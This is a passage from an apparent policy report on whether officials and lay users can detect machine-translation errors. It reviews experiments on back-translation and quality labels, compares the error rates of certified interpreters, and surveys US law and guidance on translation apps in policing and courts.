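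Users can find it hard to compare two texts even when both are in their own language. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people English texts that software had supposedly translated into Chinese and back, though the researchers had prepared all the output. Some participants saw an easy paraphrase that had lost much of the content, and others saw a version that kept more of it. People rated the more faithful version 0.58 points higher on a seven-point scale when the original was a simple story, but the difference was 0.02 when it was a passage from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* with sentences averaging 72 words.

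The question was about overall quality, so some readers may have noticed the missing content but still preferred the easier English. There were also only two examples of each kind of text. Still, the result is a reason for caution about using back-translation for court orders, whose sentences can be nearly as long as those in the *Meditations*.

At the roadside, back-translation has a more basic limitation because it only checks the user's own words. An officer can check a Spanish question by reading it translated back into English, but translating the driver's reply back into Spanish doesn't help an officer who can't read Spanish. Only the driver could use that check. The app would have to show the driver, in Spanish, what the officer had just read in English, and give the driver a way to say it was wrong.

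### Quality estimation

Software can estimate the quality of a translation instead of leaving the comparison to the user. This method, called quality estimation, does not need a correct translation to check against. It can score a whole sentence or mark individual words as doubtful.

Zouhar and colleagues also tested the second kind, highlighting in red the English words that had probably led to errors, but it did not help. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, the system scored between 0.14 and 0.37 at finding bad words. One weakness was in detecting critical errors involving numbers and names, because the system judged words mainly by the probability the translation engine had assigned them. The newer software in the experiments below is better but still misses many errors.

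The best experiment with professionals compared quality labels with back-translation. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) showed 28 sentences from hospital discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations, to 65 American physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians decided whether to give each translation to a patient, first without help and then with one of the two aids. Thirty saw a label stating that the translation was consistent with the original, kept most of its meaning or kept only some of it. The other 35 saw a back-translation into English.

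The main measure weighted each decision by the physician's confidence, *c*, on a scale of 1 to 5. A right decision added *c*/5 of a point and a wrong one subtracted *c*/5, so a wrong decision made with full confidence lost five times as many points as one made with the least confidence. Quality labels raised the average score from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation hardly changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6.

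But back-translation was much better than quality labels at helping physicians catch dangerous errors. With back-translation, 94% of physicians correctly withheld a faulty instruction about two antibiotics, compared with about 53% of those who saw labels. For the sentence "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee", 91% made the right decision with back-translation and 37% with labels.

The software's labels explain much of this. Bilingual physicians had judged that nine of the 28 translations carried at least a moderate risk of harm. The software labelled two of these as consistent with the original and five as keeping most of the meaning, and gave only two the lowest label. A doctor who trusted the labels would have had little reason to hold back the other seven.

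Quality labels did more than back-translation to help doctors accept good translations, but they left more of the dangerous errors undetected. The physicians preferred the labels, rating their confidence in using the system at work at 2.6 out of 5 with labels and 1.6 with Google's back-translation. A police department that chose between the two by asking its officers might well pick the one that leaves more serious errors undetected.

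The physicians worked in easier conditions than police do. They had written English in front of them, knew the subject and could assume that an interpreter had already gone over the instructions with the patient. The researchers chose many sentences likely to cause errors, so the physicians' overall accuracy would probably differ on ordinary text.

### Questions that test the content

A newer aid uses questions to help users compare a sentence with its back-translation. A language model generates questions about the original sentence, such as who must do something and by when, and answers each one twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. A table shows the answers side by side, with matching answers in one colour and different ones in another. If a translation of "You may appeal within 15 days" left out the deadline, a question about the deadline would have no answer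 in the back-translation.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared these question tables with three other aids. They asked English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of 20 sentences about Covid-19 were safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual person to check them first. Bilingual judges had classed half the translations as safe to share and half as unsafe. Each participant decided first without help, then with one aid. The researchers analysed answers from 72 people, about 18 for each aid.

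| Aid | Good translations accepted | Bad translations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 51% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 75% | 55% |
| Written explanation by a language model | 71% | 68% |
| Back-translation | 81% | 62% |
| Question table | 85% | 69% |

Without help, participants did no better than chance on the bad translations. Highlighting made no significant difference to overall accuracy, perhaps because it marked Spanish words that participants could not read. One participant called it useless for that reason.

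Written explanations helped people reject bad translations but also led them to reject some good ones. Participants reversed 31 of 131 correct decisions to accept a translation after reading an explanation, compared with 10 of 125 after seeing a back-translation. Yet they rated explanations, back-translations and question tables as equally helpful, so users' ratings are a poor way to choose an aid.

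Question tables and back-translation both helped people catch more bad translations and send fewer good ones for unnecessary checking. Question tables did best, but their overall lead over back-translation was not statistically significant. People using question tables still passed 31% of the bad translations as safe. If 10 of every 100 translations were bad, they would let about three bad ones through and send about 14 good ones for checking. Without any aid, they would let about five bad ones through and send 24 good ones for checking.

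These results may overstate how well both methods work. Most of the bad translations were human translations into which the researchers had inserted errors, such as a changed or missing detail. Google Translate then produced the back-translations. Because it had not made the errors, it was less likely to reverse them than in ordinary use, where the same engine usually translates in both directions. The question table would also miss *libre*, because its second set of answers comes from the back-translation.

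### Warnings and disclaimers

In *An Investigation of Warning Erroneous Chat Translations in Cross-lingual Communication* (2024), Li, Suzuki and colleagues tested mistranslation warnings in a simulated chat. Participants read messages from a supposed foreign partner and chose among three replies. They went through the chat once with warnings beside the mistranslated messages and once without. Of the 1,860 responses in English, Chinese and Japanese, about 70% rated the warnings as helpful.

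About 75% of participants also chose different replies with the warnings, or followed a different branch of the chat, though their new choices were not necessarily better. Some might have changed their answers on a second reading anyway, and the study did not measure whether people understood their partner better. The warnings were always right because the researchers had planted the errors. Real software would miss some errors and flag some good translations, and people who see many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

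To produce the bad translations, the researchers ran text through a very poor translation engine and then twenty times through Google Translate, and checked that the result was confusing. About three-quarters of English and Chinese participants said they would have noticed errors without a warning, but only just over half of Japanese participants said so. Japanese speakers often leave out the subject or object of a sentence, and some participants mistook the gaps for ordinary omissions. Some English and Chinese participants had read strange phrases as jokes or slang.

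A general disclaimer such as "This translation may contain errors", which official guidance sometimes requires, is weaker than these warnings. It applies equally to every message, so it cannot help anyone decide which one to question. It could make people more cautious overall, but they would then doubt good translations as well as bad ones. Experiments on such disclaimers in translation seem to be rare.

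### What staff say about their own judgement

Surveys of staff mostly measure their use of machine translation and their satisfaction with it. Xiao and colleagues cite Vieira's survey of British professionals, including police, as evidence that public service staff often use machine translation without formal training. Among the 65 American physicians, 17% used Google Translate about once a month when writing discharge instructions, and another 14% used it more often.

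American courts appear to use machine translation less, at least officially. In a survey by the National Center for State Courts, one of the eleven states that responded used it. The survey probably missed informal use, because state court administrators would not necessarily know when a clerk uses a translation app on a phone.

People who use these tools tend to be satisfied with them. Staff at Californian court counters rated their app well, Stockton police were content with their cameras, and the Kentucky trooper in the *Ceja-Torres* case thought he could tell when a driver was confused. The experiments give good reason to discount these impressions. In the Czech and Estonian test, people's confidence was barely related to the quality of the translation. In the museum experiment, errors did not significantly reduce confidence. Some people chatting through Google Translate learned of their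 misunderstandings only when they read the transcript.

Clinicians seem to be more wary. Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, interviewed 20 of them in the United States. Most treated machine translation as a last resort, for example when no interpreter for a rare language picked up the phone at six in the morning. Some used it only in languages they partly knew, so they could check the output. The clinicians were more willing to take a medical history through an app than to ask for a patient's consent. A kidney specialist said of consent, "Nobody would back me up for the Google Translate."

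The state troopers in the American cases did the reverse and used an app to get consent to a search. One difference may be who bears the risk. A doctor who gets invalid consent can face a lawsuit, while the most likely consequence for a trooper is that a court excludes any evidence the search finds.

The clinicians had also developed checks for conversations through human interpreters. They used plain words, watched the patient's face and asked the interpreter to repeat back what the patient had heard. Many used "teach-back", in which the patient explains the plan in their own words. An officer could do the same through an app by asking, "What did I just ask you, and what happens if you say no?" The app would also have to translate the answer, and might garble it. But a driver who had understood *buscar* as "look for" would probably mention a missing car, revealing a misunderstanding that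 a nod would not. None of the experiments above tested teach-back with translation software.

### Who took part in the experiments

The participants were museum visitors, online volunteers, physicians and people acting out a job interview. Savoldi and colleagues note in their review that research on lay users of machine translation is rare. There seem to be no experiments with police officers, asylum officials or judges. These professionals might do better than the public because they know which answers matter and can ask follow-up questions. They might also do worse, since an officer who already suspects a driver has a reason to interpret an answer as agreement, and an asylum official trained to look for contradictions may treat a translation error as one.

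Most of the experiments also tested people who had time to read. A translation spoken by a phone's synthetic voice is harder to check because the listener cannot reread it. An officer at a roadside also has to watch traffic, and a question table with several rows would be of little use there.

Even less is known about the person being questioned. In most of the studies, the English speaker had to judge the translation. Robertson and Díaz came closest to testing the position of the person being questioned. They gave the less powerful role, such as tenant or cleaner, to the participant writing in the other language, but no participant stood to lose a home or a job. They cite earlier research on migrants by Liebling and colleagues, which describes a woman in the United States who lost her job because her employer found it too hard to talk to her through an app.

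Migrants can be difficult to recruit for this research. According to Deng and colleagues, when Liebling and colleagues interviewed migrants in India about translation tools, some women would not take part without their husband's permission or presence, so the sample was mostly men. People who are afraid of the police or waiting for an asylum decision may be even harder to recruit, and they have reason to say they understood everything.

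A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Officers could practice stops with Spanish-speaking volunteers playing drivers, using a translation app that inserted a few known errors, including *buscar* for "search". Researchers would then ask the officer and the volunteer separately what the driver had agreed to and whether the driver had felt free to refuse.

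## Professional interpreters: standards and error rates

Certified interpreters seem the natural standard for judging a translation app because, unlike an app, they can tell a court which exam they passed and which code of conduct they follow. But many people who interpret for police and asylum officials have never taken an exam, and those who have passed one still make mistakes.

### What the exams require

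The US federal courts test candidates with a written exam in English and Spanish, followed by an oral exam, according to US Courts' *Federal Court Interpreter Certification Examination*. The oral exam covers consecutive interpreting, simultaneous interpreting (speaking while the other person is still talking) and sight translation (reading a document aloud in the other language). The courts limited the August 2026 oral exam to 400 candidates, according to US Courts' *Federal Court Interpreters*. They offer no training and hold the exam only in Spanish, so interpreters of languages such as Dari or Tigrinya have no federal exam to take. An archived page, US Courts' *Interpreter Categories*, also mentions certification programmes in Navajo and Haitian Creole.

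State courts test more languages. Delaware requires candidates to score at least 70% overall and 70% on each of four sections (Delaware Courts' *Court Interpreter Program*). In Oregon, the consecutive interpreting section lasts 22 to 30 minutes, includes statements of up to 45 words and allows candidates to ask for only two repeats (Oregon Courts' *Court Interpreting Oral Examination*).

Most candidates fail the oral exam for court interpreter certification. New Jersey Courts put the failure rate for their exam at 89%, and Oregon Courts report that about 18% of candidates passed over 15 years. Yet the exam tests only for "the minimum skills necessary to interpret in a legal setting", according to North Carolina Courts' *Passing Rates for NC Court Interpreter Certification Oral Examination*.

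Australia's national certifying body, NAATI, offers a specialist credential for legal interpreters. According to its *Certified Specialist Legal Interpreter*, candidates must already be certified interpreters and have further legal training or experience. They must score 70% on a 60-question knowledge test and then pass four interpreting tasks. At least two examiners grade each task separately, in bands from 1 (the best) to 5, and candidates need at least Band 2 on every criterion. Under NAATI's *Assessment Rubric* (2024), an interpreter can pass with errors that have a minor effect on the meaning, but fails for a single error that critically affects the purpose of the communication. NAATI offers the test in seven languages, including Australian sign language.

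In England and Wales, the usual qualification for police and court work is the Diploma in Public Service Interpreting. Holders can join the National Register of Public Service Interpreters, but joining is voluntary.

### Codes of conduct

Codes of conduct differ between countries, but they generally require interpreters to interpret everything, stay neutral, keep what they hear confidential, ask when something is unclear and correct their own mistakes. A breach can invalidate a trial. A judge in Ontario declared a mistrial after finding that an accredited interpreter had left out some of a man's testimony, added words and got others wrong (Canadian Lawyer's *New ruling shows continuing gap in court interpretation services*). In 2015, Scottish appeal judges decided that a woman accused of assaulting an 86-year-old man had not had a fair trial because the interpreter for his evidence was not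 neutral (Law Society of Scotland's *Trial tainted by non-neutral interpreter, appeal court rules* (2015)).

A Romanian interpreter told Snaresbrook Crown Court in London that the alleged victim of a burglary had "bitten" the defendant, when the defendant had said "beaten". The mistake surfaced when the prosecutor asked for medical evidence of the bite mark. According to the defence solicitor, quoted in the Law Gazette, the interpreter made the mistake on Tuesday and kept quiet until Friday, and the trial collapsed.

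Software meets some of these duties more easily than others. It is not related to anyone involved and has no private conversations with the officer, so it avoids the most obvious kinds of partiality, though it can still favour one account by making an attacker male by default. It can in principle translate everything it receives, but the phone in the *Carmenates* case left many of the driver's answers untranslated, and the system in the Surrey mock trial dropped whole questions. Confidentiality depends on the product and the contract. Sandra Hale, a specialist in legal interpreting at the University of New South Wales, says in Open Forum's *Lost in translation* (2026) that uploading confidential documents to free tools is a serious breach of professional ethics.

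Asking for clarification is harder for a translation app. The Californian counter app guessed at the missing pronoun in *si me hace algo* instead of asking the speaker. A developer could set up a language model to ask the speaker to clarify an ambiguous sentence before translating it, but the apps in the American cases and the Californian logs produced a translation without asking.

An interpreter who realises from a later answer that they mistranslated an earlier one can tell the judge. Some live translation programs revise the text on the screen as more speech arrives, but they do so within seconds and nobody points out the change to the listener. A future program could search the whole conversation for contradictions, but a person would have to decide whether each one came from the witness or the translation.

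Software also cannot take responsibility. AUSIT (2025), the Australian professional body for translators and interpreters, says its members are accountable for their work and liable for errors, and that providers who use AI must tell their clients. An officer who uses an app has no interpreter to hold responsible. In the Kansas case, prosecutors tried to blame Google for the mistake, but the judge held it against the trooper.

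### Trained and untrained interpreters in a police interview

In one large experiment in Sydney, 100 people each interpreted a scripted police interview between English and Spanish (Goodman-Delahunty, 2019, *Interpreting in Interrogations and in Court*). Of these, 45 had formal training in interpreting and 55 did not. The interview lasted about half an hour and was adapted from a real drug case. Professional actors played the officer and the suspect, and they did not know which interpreters had training.

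Hale, Goodman-Delahunty and Martschuk (2020), in *Interactional management in a simulated police interview*, point out that earlier comparisons had concentrated on accuracy of content. The Sydney markers marked out of 100, with 30 marks available for content, 15 each for style and rapport, and 10 each for legal terminology, correct procedure, management of the conversation and command of both languages.

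Trained interpreters did better than untrained ones on every measure of accuracy. The groups differed by 1.98 standard deviations in errors and omissions. If both groups' results followed bell curves of the same width, the typical trained interpreter would have done better than about 98% of the untrained group. This difference doesn't measure how many mistakes either group made.

Trained interpreters kept 85% of the officer's attempts to build rapport, compared with 60% for untrained participants. Some of the untrained group's changes only removed politeness, as when "Can you please ask him what they found?" became "What did they find?" More seriously, untrained participants held side conversations, left some remarks uninterpreted, and changed the officer's "I" to "we", which put them on the side of the police. Only 57% of them thought an interpreter should be neutral and report everything,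 compared with 89% of the trained group.

Participants were not randomly assigned to training, so part of the gap may reflect who seeks it. Half the participants received a short guide to rapport. The guide improved the untrained group's rapport and procedure but made no difference to the trained group, who still did better. This suggests that training helps partly by teaching interpreters what their job is.

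Other experiments have found that untrained bilinguals do about as well as interpreters. Goodman-Delahunty attributes the conflicting results partly to unrealistic tasks, short samples and very small numbers of participants; one study had only six interpreters. Studies that count anyone paid for the work as an interpreter may also be comparing two largely untrained groups.

### Error counts from hospitals

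Hospital studies have counted errors in real conversations, which researchers can seldom do in police stations. In 2012, Flores and colleagues analysed recordings of 57 visits by Spanish-speaking families to children's emergency departments in Massachusetts. The review *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes* reports their finding that 12% of professional interpreters' errors could have had clinical consequences, compared with 22% for ad hoc interpreters and 20% where nobody interpreted. For professionals with more than 100 hours of training, the share was 2%.

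The figures for an ad hoc interpreter and no interpreter are similar, but they measure the share of errors that were serious, not the number of errors. An interpreter who made three errors, one of them serious, would have a higher share than one who made 50, ten of them serious. The figures also vary widely between studies. *The Effect of Language Barrier and Non-professional Interpreters*, a study in an emergency department, classed about half of all errors as important, and it cites an earlier study by Flores and colleagues that put the share at 63%.

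Comparable error counts for asylum interviews seem to be rare. Court judgments show that interpreters make serious mistakes in these interviews, but not how often. In *DVO16*, which reached the High Court of Australia in 2021, an official asked an Ahwazi Arab from Iran what he meant by persecution for his "ethnicity", and the interpreter made numerous errors in that exchange. The authority that reviewed asylum refusals like his normally relied on the recording and did not interview the applicant again (Bar News' *Errors of interpretation and the Immigration Assessment Authority*), so the misinterpreted interview was his main chance to explain.

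Officials are often as unaware of a human interpreter's errors as they are of an app's. In a Vietnamese case in Queensland Judgments, the police officer did not know that the interpreter was underqualified and was misinterpreting the interview. *Translated Transcripts From Covert Recordings Used for Evidence in Court* found significant errors in translations of tapped phone calls that Australian prosecutors had used in organised crime cases, and the courts had missed many of them. In the Ontario trial, the people who noticed the errors were a second interpreter, who had no accreditation, and a juror, who passed the judge a note.

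### More than 200 alleged errors in a Victorian trial

In January 2026, the Supreme Court of Victoria was hearing a case against a man facing 12 charges, including seven of aggravated servitude, over the alleged exploitation of his former wife and their six children. The former wife, a key prosecution witness, testified in Arabic through a court-appointed interpreter. She first gave evidence to a jury in November 2024, but the judge discharged that jury for unrelated reasons, and the court recorded her testimony for a later jury.

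The defence then hired a second interpreter, who held a NAATI credential, to check the first one's work. The second interpreter listed more than 200 omissions, additions and mistranslations, and the defence argued that about 100 of them were prejudicial. Robbie (2026) gives the fullest account in *Supreme Court trial continues despite interpreter making over 200 errors*.

In the original English version of one passage that Robbie quotes, the accused picked up a metal bar and struck one of the children. In the corrected version, he hit the television. The defence said the interpreter had also added violence, threats and injuries elsewhere, and that the errors made the witness seem completely unaware of what was going on around her, although her own words showed some understanding.

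Justice John Ross Champion looked at a sample of 43 passages and refused to exclude the evidence. He ruled that the errors had to be assessed one by one, since some mattered far more than others. The jury would get an amended transcript, with missing words restored and wrong passages replaced by an agreed version. The interpreter's additions would be marked so that jurors could disregard them.

The count came from an interpreter working for one side, and the label "prejudicial" came from the defence. Even so, the error in the television example would be enough to fail a candidate in NAATI's legal exam. The error rate can't be calculated because the length of the testimony is missing. If the testimony ran to 50,000 words, 200 errors would be one in every 250 words, a lower rate than the one in about 190 for the two accredited interpreters in the Polish test. If it ran to 5,000 words, the Victorian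 interpreter made an error every 25 words, which is dreadful.

The judge could repair the damage because the witness's Arabic still existed.

### Why the scores can't be compared

The 70% pass mark for certified interpreters and the 88% accuracy score for software measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the software is better than a certified interpreter.

In American state interpreter exams, raters check words and phrases that the examiners chose in advance for their difficulty, such as idioms, numbers and legal terms. Oregon's consecutive section has 90 of these points, and a candidate can miss 27 and still pass. Raters don't score the rest of the testimony, which is mostly easier.

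The candidate who barely passed in Oregon with 70% would score about 98.7% under the NTR model used in the Surrey researchers' mock trial, assuming a 1,000-word script and no mistakes beyond the 27 already counted. NTR deducts half a point for a standard error, so the candidate would lose 13.5 points out of 1,000.

Suppose another candidate's only mistake is to turn "hit the television" into "hit the child". Under NTR, the candidate loses one point and scores 99.9%. Oregon's raters deduct one point, or nothing if the phrase wasn't on their list, while NAATI's examiners fail the candidate.

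Exam candidates also hear slang, legal argument and long answers at a fixed pace, while many software tests use edited text or a clear recording. In Sydney, fewer than a third of the marks were for content, and a translation app could not have earned the marks for explaining its role or stopping two people from talking at once. Including those marks may be an unfair test of an app for a short exchange about a parking fine, but it is reasonable for an interview about a kilogram of methylamphetamine.

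Interpreters and translation software can be compared reliably only when both translate the same speech and the same graders mark the results. Few studies have done this, and almost all of those in legal settings used mock trials.

### Who would have interpreted otherwise

The alternative to a translation app varies from one encounter to the next, and it is usually not a professionally qualified interpreter. What a person loses when an agency uses the app therefore depends on what the alternative was.

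In Orange County's child protection cases, the court's translation system replaced interpreters, so parents lost a trained person who could notice and flag a doubtful passage. At California court counters, the alternative to the translation app was often a telephone interpreter. A ten-minute call would cost less than $20 at the prices the state's commission quoted.

Hale says that the quality of telephone interpreting can suffer without visual cues, and Goodman-Delahunty found that remote interpreters use more words but convey less information. However, a telephone interpreter can still ask what "it" refers to, and a clerk can reach one within minutes if the language is common.

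In many other encounters, the alternative to an app is a relative, a bilingual officer or a stranger in the waiting room. An app is probably better than some of these people, who may shield a violent husband or soften an answer out of embarrassment. But in languages such as Somali, where the Seattle hospital found serious errors in nearly every section, an untrained bilingual may still be far safer.

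The alternative to machine translation is often no language help at all. Before hospital interpreting standards appeared in the 1990s, 46% of American medical encounters with patients who spoke little English had no language help, and only 15% had a professional interpreter (*Linguistic Barriers in U.S. Neuropsychological Assessment*). Hospitals have improved since, but no help is still a realistic comparison for someone filling in an asylum form alone in detention, or asking a court clerk in Pasadena for help when no bilingual colleague is in.

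### Shortages, delays and time

The exam results explain part of the shortage. If only one or two candidates in ten pass, a state needs hundreds of candidates to gain a few dozen interpreters, and a small language community may not have ten candidates. Australia's court standards sort languages into four tiers by how many certified interpreters each has, according to LSJ's *Lost in translation*.

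Authorities have rules for using less qualified interpreters. The Victorian Government wants agencies to use Certified Interpreters but accepts that a less qualified person may be the only option. According to New Jersey Courts, a candidate who scores 50% to 69% on an exam section, meets certain other criteria and completes a court programme can work as a trainee. Trainees can work only when no approved interpreter is reasonably available, and for no more than two years before passing.

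Failures in Britain's interpreting service forced courts to adjourn more than 2,600 trials between 2011 and 2015, according to Ministry of Justice figures cited by Goodman-Delahunty. Members of Parliament blamed a privatised contract that cut costs, and said suspects had been held in custody unnecessarily. These figures are a decade old, but Hale and her colleague Ludmila Stern said in 2026 that demand for interpreters in Australia was still rising faster than the workforce.

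Even when an interpreter is available, interpreting also lengthens the interview. Goodman-Delahunty reports that in a later experiment with 103 interpreters of Spanish, Mandarin and Arabic, a simulated interview that lasted 16 minutes in one language took 33 to 49 minutes with consecutive interpreting. An app that waits for each speaker to finish would not save much of that time, and its savings come from not having to find, book and pay an interpreter.

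### Available help and the help a person is owed

Supporters of translation software can reasonably argue that it should be compared with the help actually available, since there may be no certified Tigrinya interpreter. If an app helps a frightened woman find the right form today, and the alternative is to send her away, its error rate relative to a court interpreter's is irrelevant. Waiting for a qualified interpreter can also do harm, as it did to the British suspects in custody.

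The opposing argument is that a shortage of interpreters is the state's problem and does not reduce the other person's rights. Under *R. v. Tran*, a 1994 Supreme Court of Canada decision, an accused person is not entitled to perfect interpretation, but errors that affect comprehension can support a claim that the trial was unfair (Law360 Canada). That test does not depend on how hard the interpreter was to find. In Victoria, Australia, a judge excluded admissions by an elderly Italian man with limited English because police had questioned him without an interpreter (Human Rights Law Centre, *Supreme Court of Victoria excludes admissions made by Italian speaker*).

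Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear who needs the conversation. When a visitor wants a restraining order, having no translation hurts the visitor, so it is fair to compare the app with no translation. When a trooper wants consent to search a car, having no translation means the trooper doesn't get it. The driver loses nothing, and a bad translation can only make the driver worse off. Asylum interviews are harder to judge because both sides need them. The applicant wants a decision, perhaps urgently, but an inaccurate record may hurt them more than a delay.

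The agency also partly decides "what is really available". The Kansas judge did not accept that the trooper had no better option, and the Pennsylvania trooper had Spanish consent forms in his car. If an agency treats the app as good enough, it will book fewer interpreters, and fewer people will have reason to prepare for an exam that most candidates fail. The shortage that justified the app could then get worse. Nobody seems to have measured whether this is happening in courts or police forces.

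New Jersey's trainee rule suggests how an agency could use a weaker substitute without treating it as adequate. The court knows that the trainee has not passed the required test, must first look for a better interpreter, and sets an end date for the arrangement. A trooper who uses a phone to translate at the roadside is under none of these conditions unless the department imposes them.

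## What laws and official guidance allow

Few laws mention translation software. Most require an agency to communicate properly with people or give them an interpreter, but leave open whether an app would meet that requirement. The rules and guidance that cover software range from keeping it out of the courtroom to letting each agency decide.

### Title VI and "meaningful access"

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids organisations that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. It applies to state courts and to the many police departments that take federal grants. The Act doesn't mention language, but the Supreme Court held in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974) that it requires federally funded programmes to give people who speak little English meaningful access.

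The Justice Department defined meaningful access as "accurate, timely, and effective communication" at no cost to the person, in a policy that California Rural Legal Assistance quotes. It also may not be inferior to the access English speakers get. Translation apps are free and quick, so the dispute is about their accuracy. In 2011 the department's Civil Rights Division strongly discouraged unreviewed machine translation, even with a disclaimer, according to Spulak. A 2022 article on the government site Digital.gov made an exception for emergencies, when staff could use software to get the gist of a foreign-language text but then had to send the original to a competent translator.

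The department also required human translation in its settlements, which bind only the parties that sign them. A 2024 agreement with the Cherry Creek school district defined "translation" as work by a human translator and explicitly excluded Google Translate. In another settlement, Fort Bend County promised not to rely solely on automatic services for written material.

The clearest federal rule on machine translation covers healthcare. Under 45 C.F.R. Part 92, a federally funded health provider that uses machine translation must have a qualified human translator review it in any of these cases:

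- the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

A written rights warning would meet at least the first two conditions, but the rule doesn't cover police. A trooper can therefore show a driver an unchecked machine translation of a request to search the car without breaking the federal rule that a hospital would break by handing out an unchecked Somali discharge sheet.

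### The federal change of 2025

On 1 March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. It also revoked an order from 2000 that required federal agencies to improve access for people with limited English. The Department of Justice's *Notice of Rescission of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients* (2025) then withdrew the department's main Title VI guidance on language, from 2002.

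Title VI applies to organisations that receive federal money, while the revoked order applied to the federal government's own services. Local police and state courts therefore still have their Title VI duties, as the National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* stresses for recipients in general. The revocation affected the immigration agencies more, because the order had been their general instruction to provide language help. The constitutional right to due process still applies in deportation hearings.

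In the Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (2025), a memo to all federal agencies dated 14 July, the Attorney General encouraged them to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" with people who have limited English. The advice appeared under the heading "Use Technology to Save Costs". She did not define responsible use, set an accuracy level or require human review. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) noted that the government's own how-to resource on translation technology still called for a human translator.

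The memo called for accurate translation of "mission critical" information, with a note that the English version is authoritative. That note puts the risk of a translation error on the reader, because if a Spanish notice gives the wrong deadline, the agency can point to the English version, which the reader could not understand.

The Attorney General also narrowed the department's reading of Title VI. She argued that language is not the same as national origin, citing a 2004 case in which a judge found that police in Chico, California, had not discriminated by national origin when they failed to provide interpreters for Hmong crime victims. In December the Department of Justice (2025) removed "disparate impact" from its Title VI regulations. Under the old text, a practice could be unlawful because of its effect on a national group, regardless of intent.

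Suppose a police department uses an app for everyone who speaks no English, and the app works well in Spanish but badly in Somali. Before the change, federal officials could have acted on the unequal effect alone. Now they would need evidence that the department meant to discriminate. Somali speakers could not have sued over the effect before or after the change, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot enforce the regulations on unequal effects.

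Some federal duties remain. The Department of Justice did not list for deletion a separate regulation that requires reasonable steps to provide written information in appropriate languages, and California Rural Legal Assistance was still relying on that regulation in August 2026. In its 2025 notice, the department also reminded recipients of federal funding that denying language help can be evidence of discrimination. State law may go further. California requires "full and equal access" to state-funded programmes, and its regulations treat failure to take appropriate steps to provide interpreters or translated material as discrimination.

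The Department of Homeland Security (2026) adopted a matching Title VI rule in June 2026. In July, its *Notice of Rescission of Guidance to Federal Financial Assistance Recipients* (2026) withdrew the department's 2011 guidance. The department reminded recipients that language help "may be required under certain circumstances", a weaker reminder than the Justice Department's.

Replacement guidance is late. The Attorney General promised a draft within 180 days, or by about 10 January 2026, but in July the Department of Homeland Security was still referring to "future" Justice Department guidance. In the meantime, the government's language access site, lep.gov, went offline, according to the Department of Justice's *Limited English Proficiency* (2025). Police chiefs have had little federal guidance on how to use translation apps responsibly.

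Other federal bodies have continued to ask for human review. A December 2025 buying guide from the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, advises against using machine translation without it. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights sent its report *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) to the President and Congress on 18 May. According to California Rural Legal Assistance, the report calls for human reviewers whenever an agency uses machine translation or AI, and for a further check by a qualified proofreader or by people with a stake in the text. The commission, which has members from both parties, approved the report unanimously, but the commission's role is advisory and agencies can ignore the recommendations.

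The Language Access for All Act of 2026, proposed in Congress, is meant to counter the executive order (Slator, *New Federal Language Access Bill Proposed in US House of Representatives*).

### Guidance for state courts

Spulak's 2025 guide for the National Center for State Courts gives the most detailed advice on machine translation for any of the three settings. Spulak advises courts never to use machine translation for court events, for legal or procedural information, or for long or complicated conversations. Spulak says they should use qualified interpreters in the courtroom, and interpreters or bilingual staff elsewhere whenever possible.

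That leaves a short list of conversations in which staff might use an app:

- **Directions.** A clerk can say where the toilets or the self-help centre are. Spulak is more cautious about directions to a particular courtroom or filing window, because a person sent to the wrong place may miss a hearing or a deadline.
- **Referrals.** A clerk can direct someone to a legal aid office or another court service. That service must then provide an interpreter and not carry on with the app.
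- **First questions.** Staff can find out roughly what a person needs in order to arrange the right help.

The last of these will be the hardest to keep within the guidance. A visitor asked what she needs may start describing what her husband did the night before, and she has no reason to stop when the conversation goes beyond what the guidance allows. Spulak recognises that simple conversations can become complex, and wants courts to give staff criteria and training for noticing when this happens. Most of the published conversations from the California counter app went beyond these limits.

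Courts can also use software to draft translations of forms, instructions or transcripts if a professional legal translator reviews them. After staff at the National Center for State Courts saw one court's pilot system repeatedly translate "court" as a sports court, Spulak suggests a custom engine for legal vocabulary, though its translations would still need human review.

Spulak asks courts to get informed consent for in-person conversations. The court should explain that software is translating, what its limits are and what happens to the data, and should let the person refuse data storage. A professional has to translate this explanation in advance. If the app translated it, the court would be using the app before getting consent, and a translation error could make that consent worthless.

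Spulak also recommends that courts have a grievance procedure that sets out how to complain, who decides, what evidence counts and what remedy is available. People who use it should keep their right to sue or appeal. The procedure depends on another of Spulak's recommendations, that courts store the software's inputs and outputs. Stored conversations create a privacy risk, so the guide recommends that courts decide who can see and reuse them.

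The guide is not binding, and it predates Google's move of its translation app to Gemini. Spulak tells courts to reassess the technology regularly. Better engines could justify allowing machine translation in more conversations, but courts would still have reason to get consent and keep records.

### What professional bodies ask for

The SAFE-AI Task Force, which writes guidelines for AI in interpreting, accepts the technology under certain conditions. As Spulak summarises its 2024 guidance, people must be able to

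- accept or decline AI, knowing that a human will be available in reasonable time
- refuse data collection without penalty
- switch between AI and a human at any point
- report errors or harm through a simple procedure
- get clear explanations of privacy, confidentiality and how much of the interpreting AI is doing.

A court counter with a telephone interpreter could meet these conditions. Police would struggle to meet them at a roadside stop, where a driver who declines the app may have to wait for someone who speaks Spanish. They could at least carry a card, translated in advance, that explains the choice.

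The American Translators Association considers free translation software useful for getting a rough idea of a foreign text. It wants human review even for custom engines. Its members have a financial interest in that position, but the Seattle hospital test and the user experiments support its warning that people who cannot read both languages will not know whether the translation is correct.

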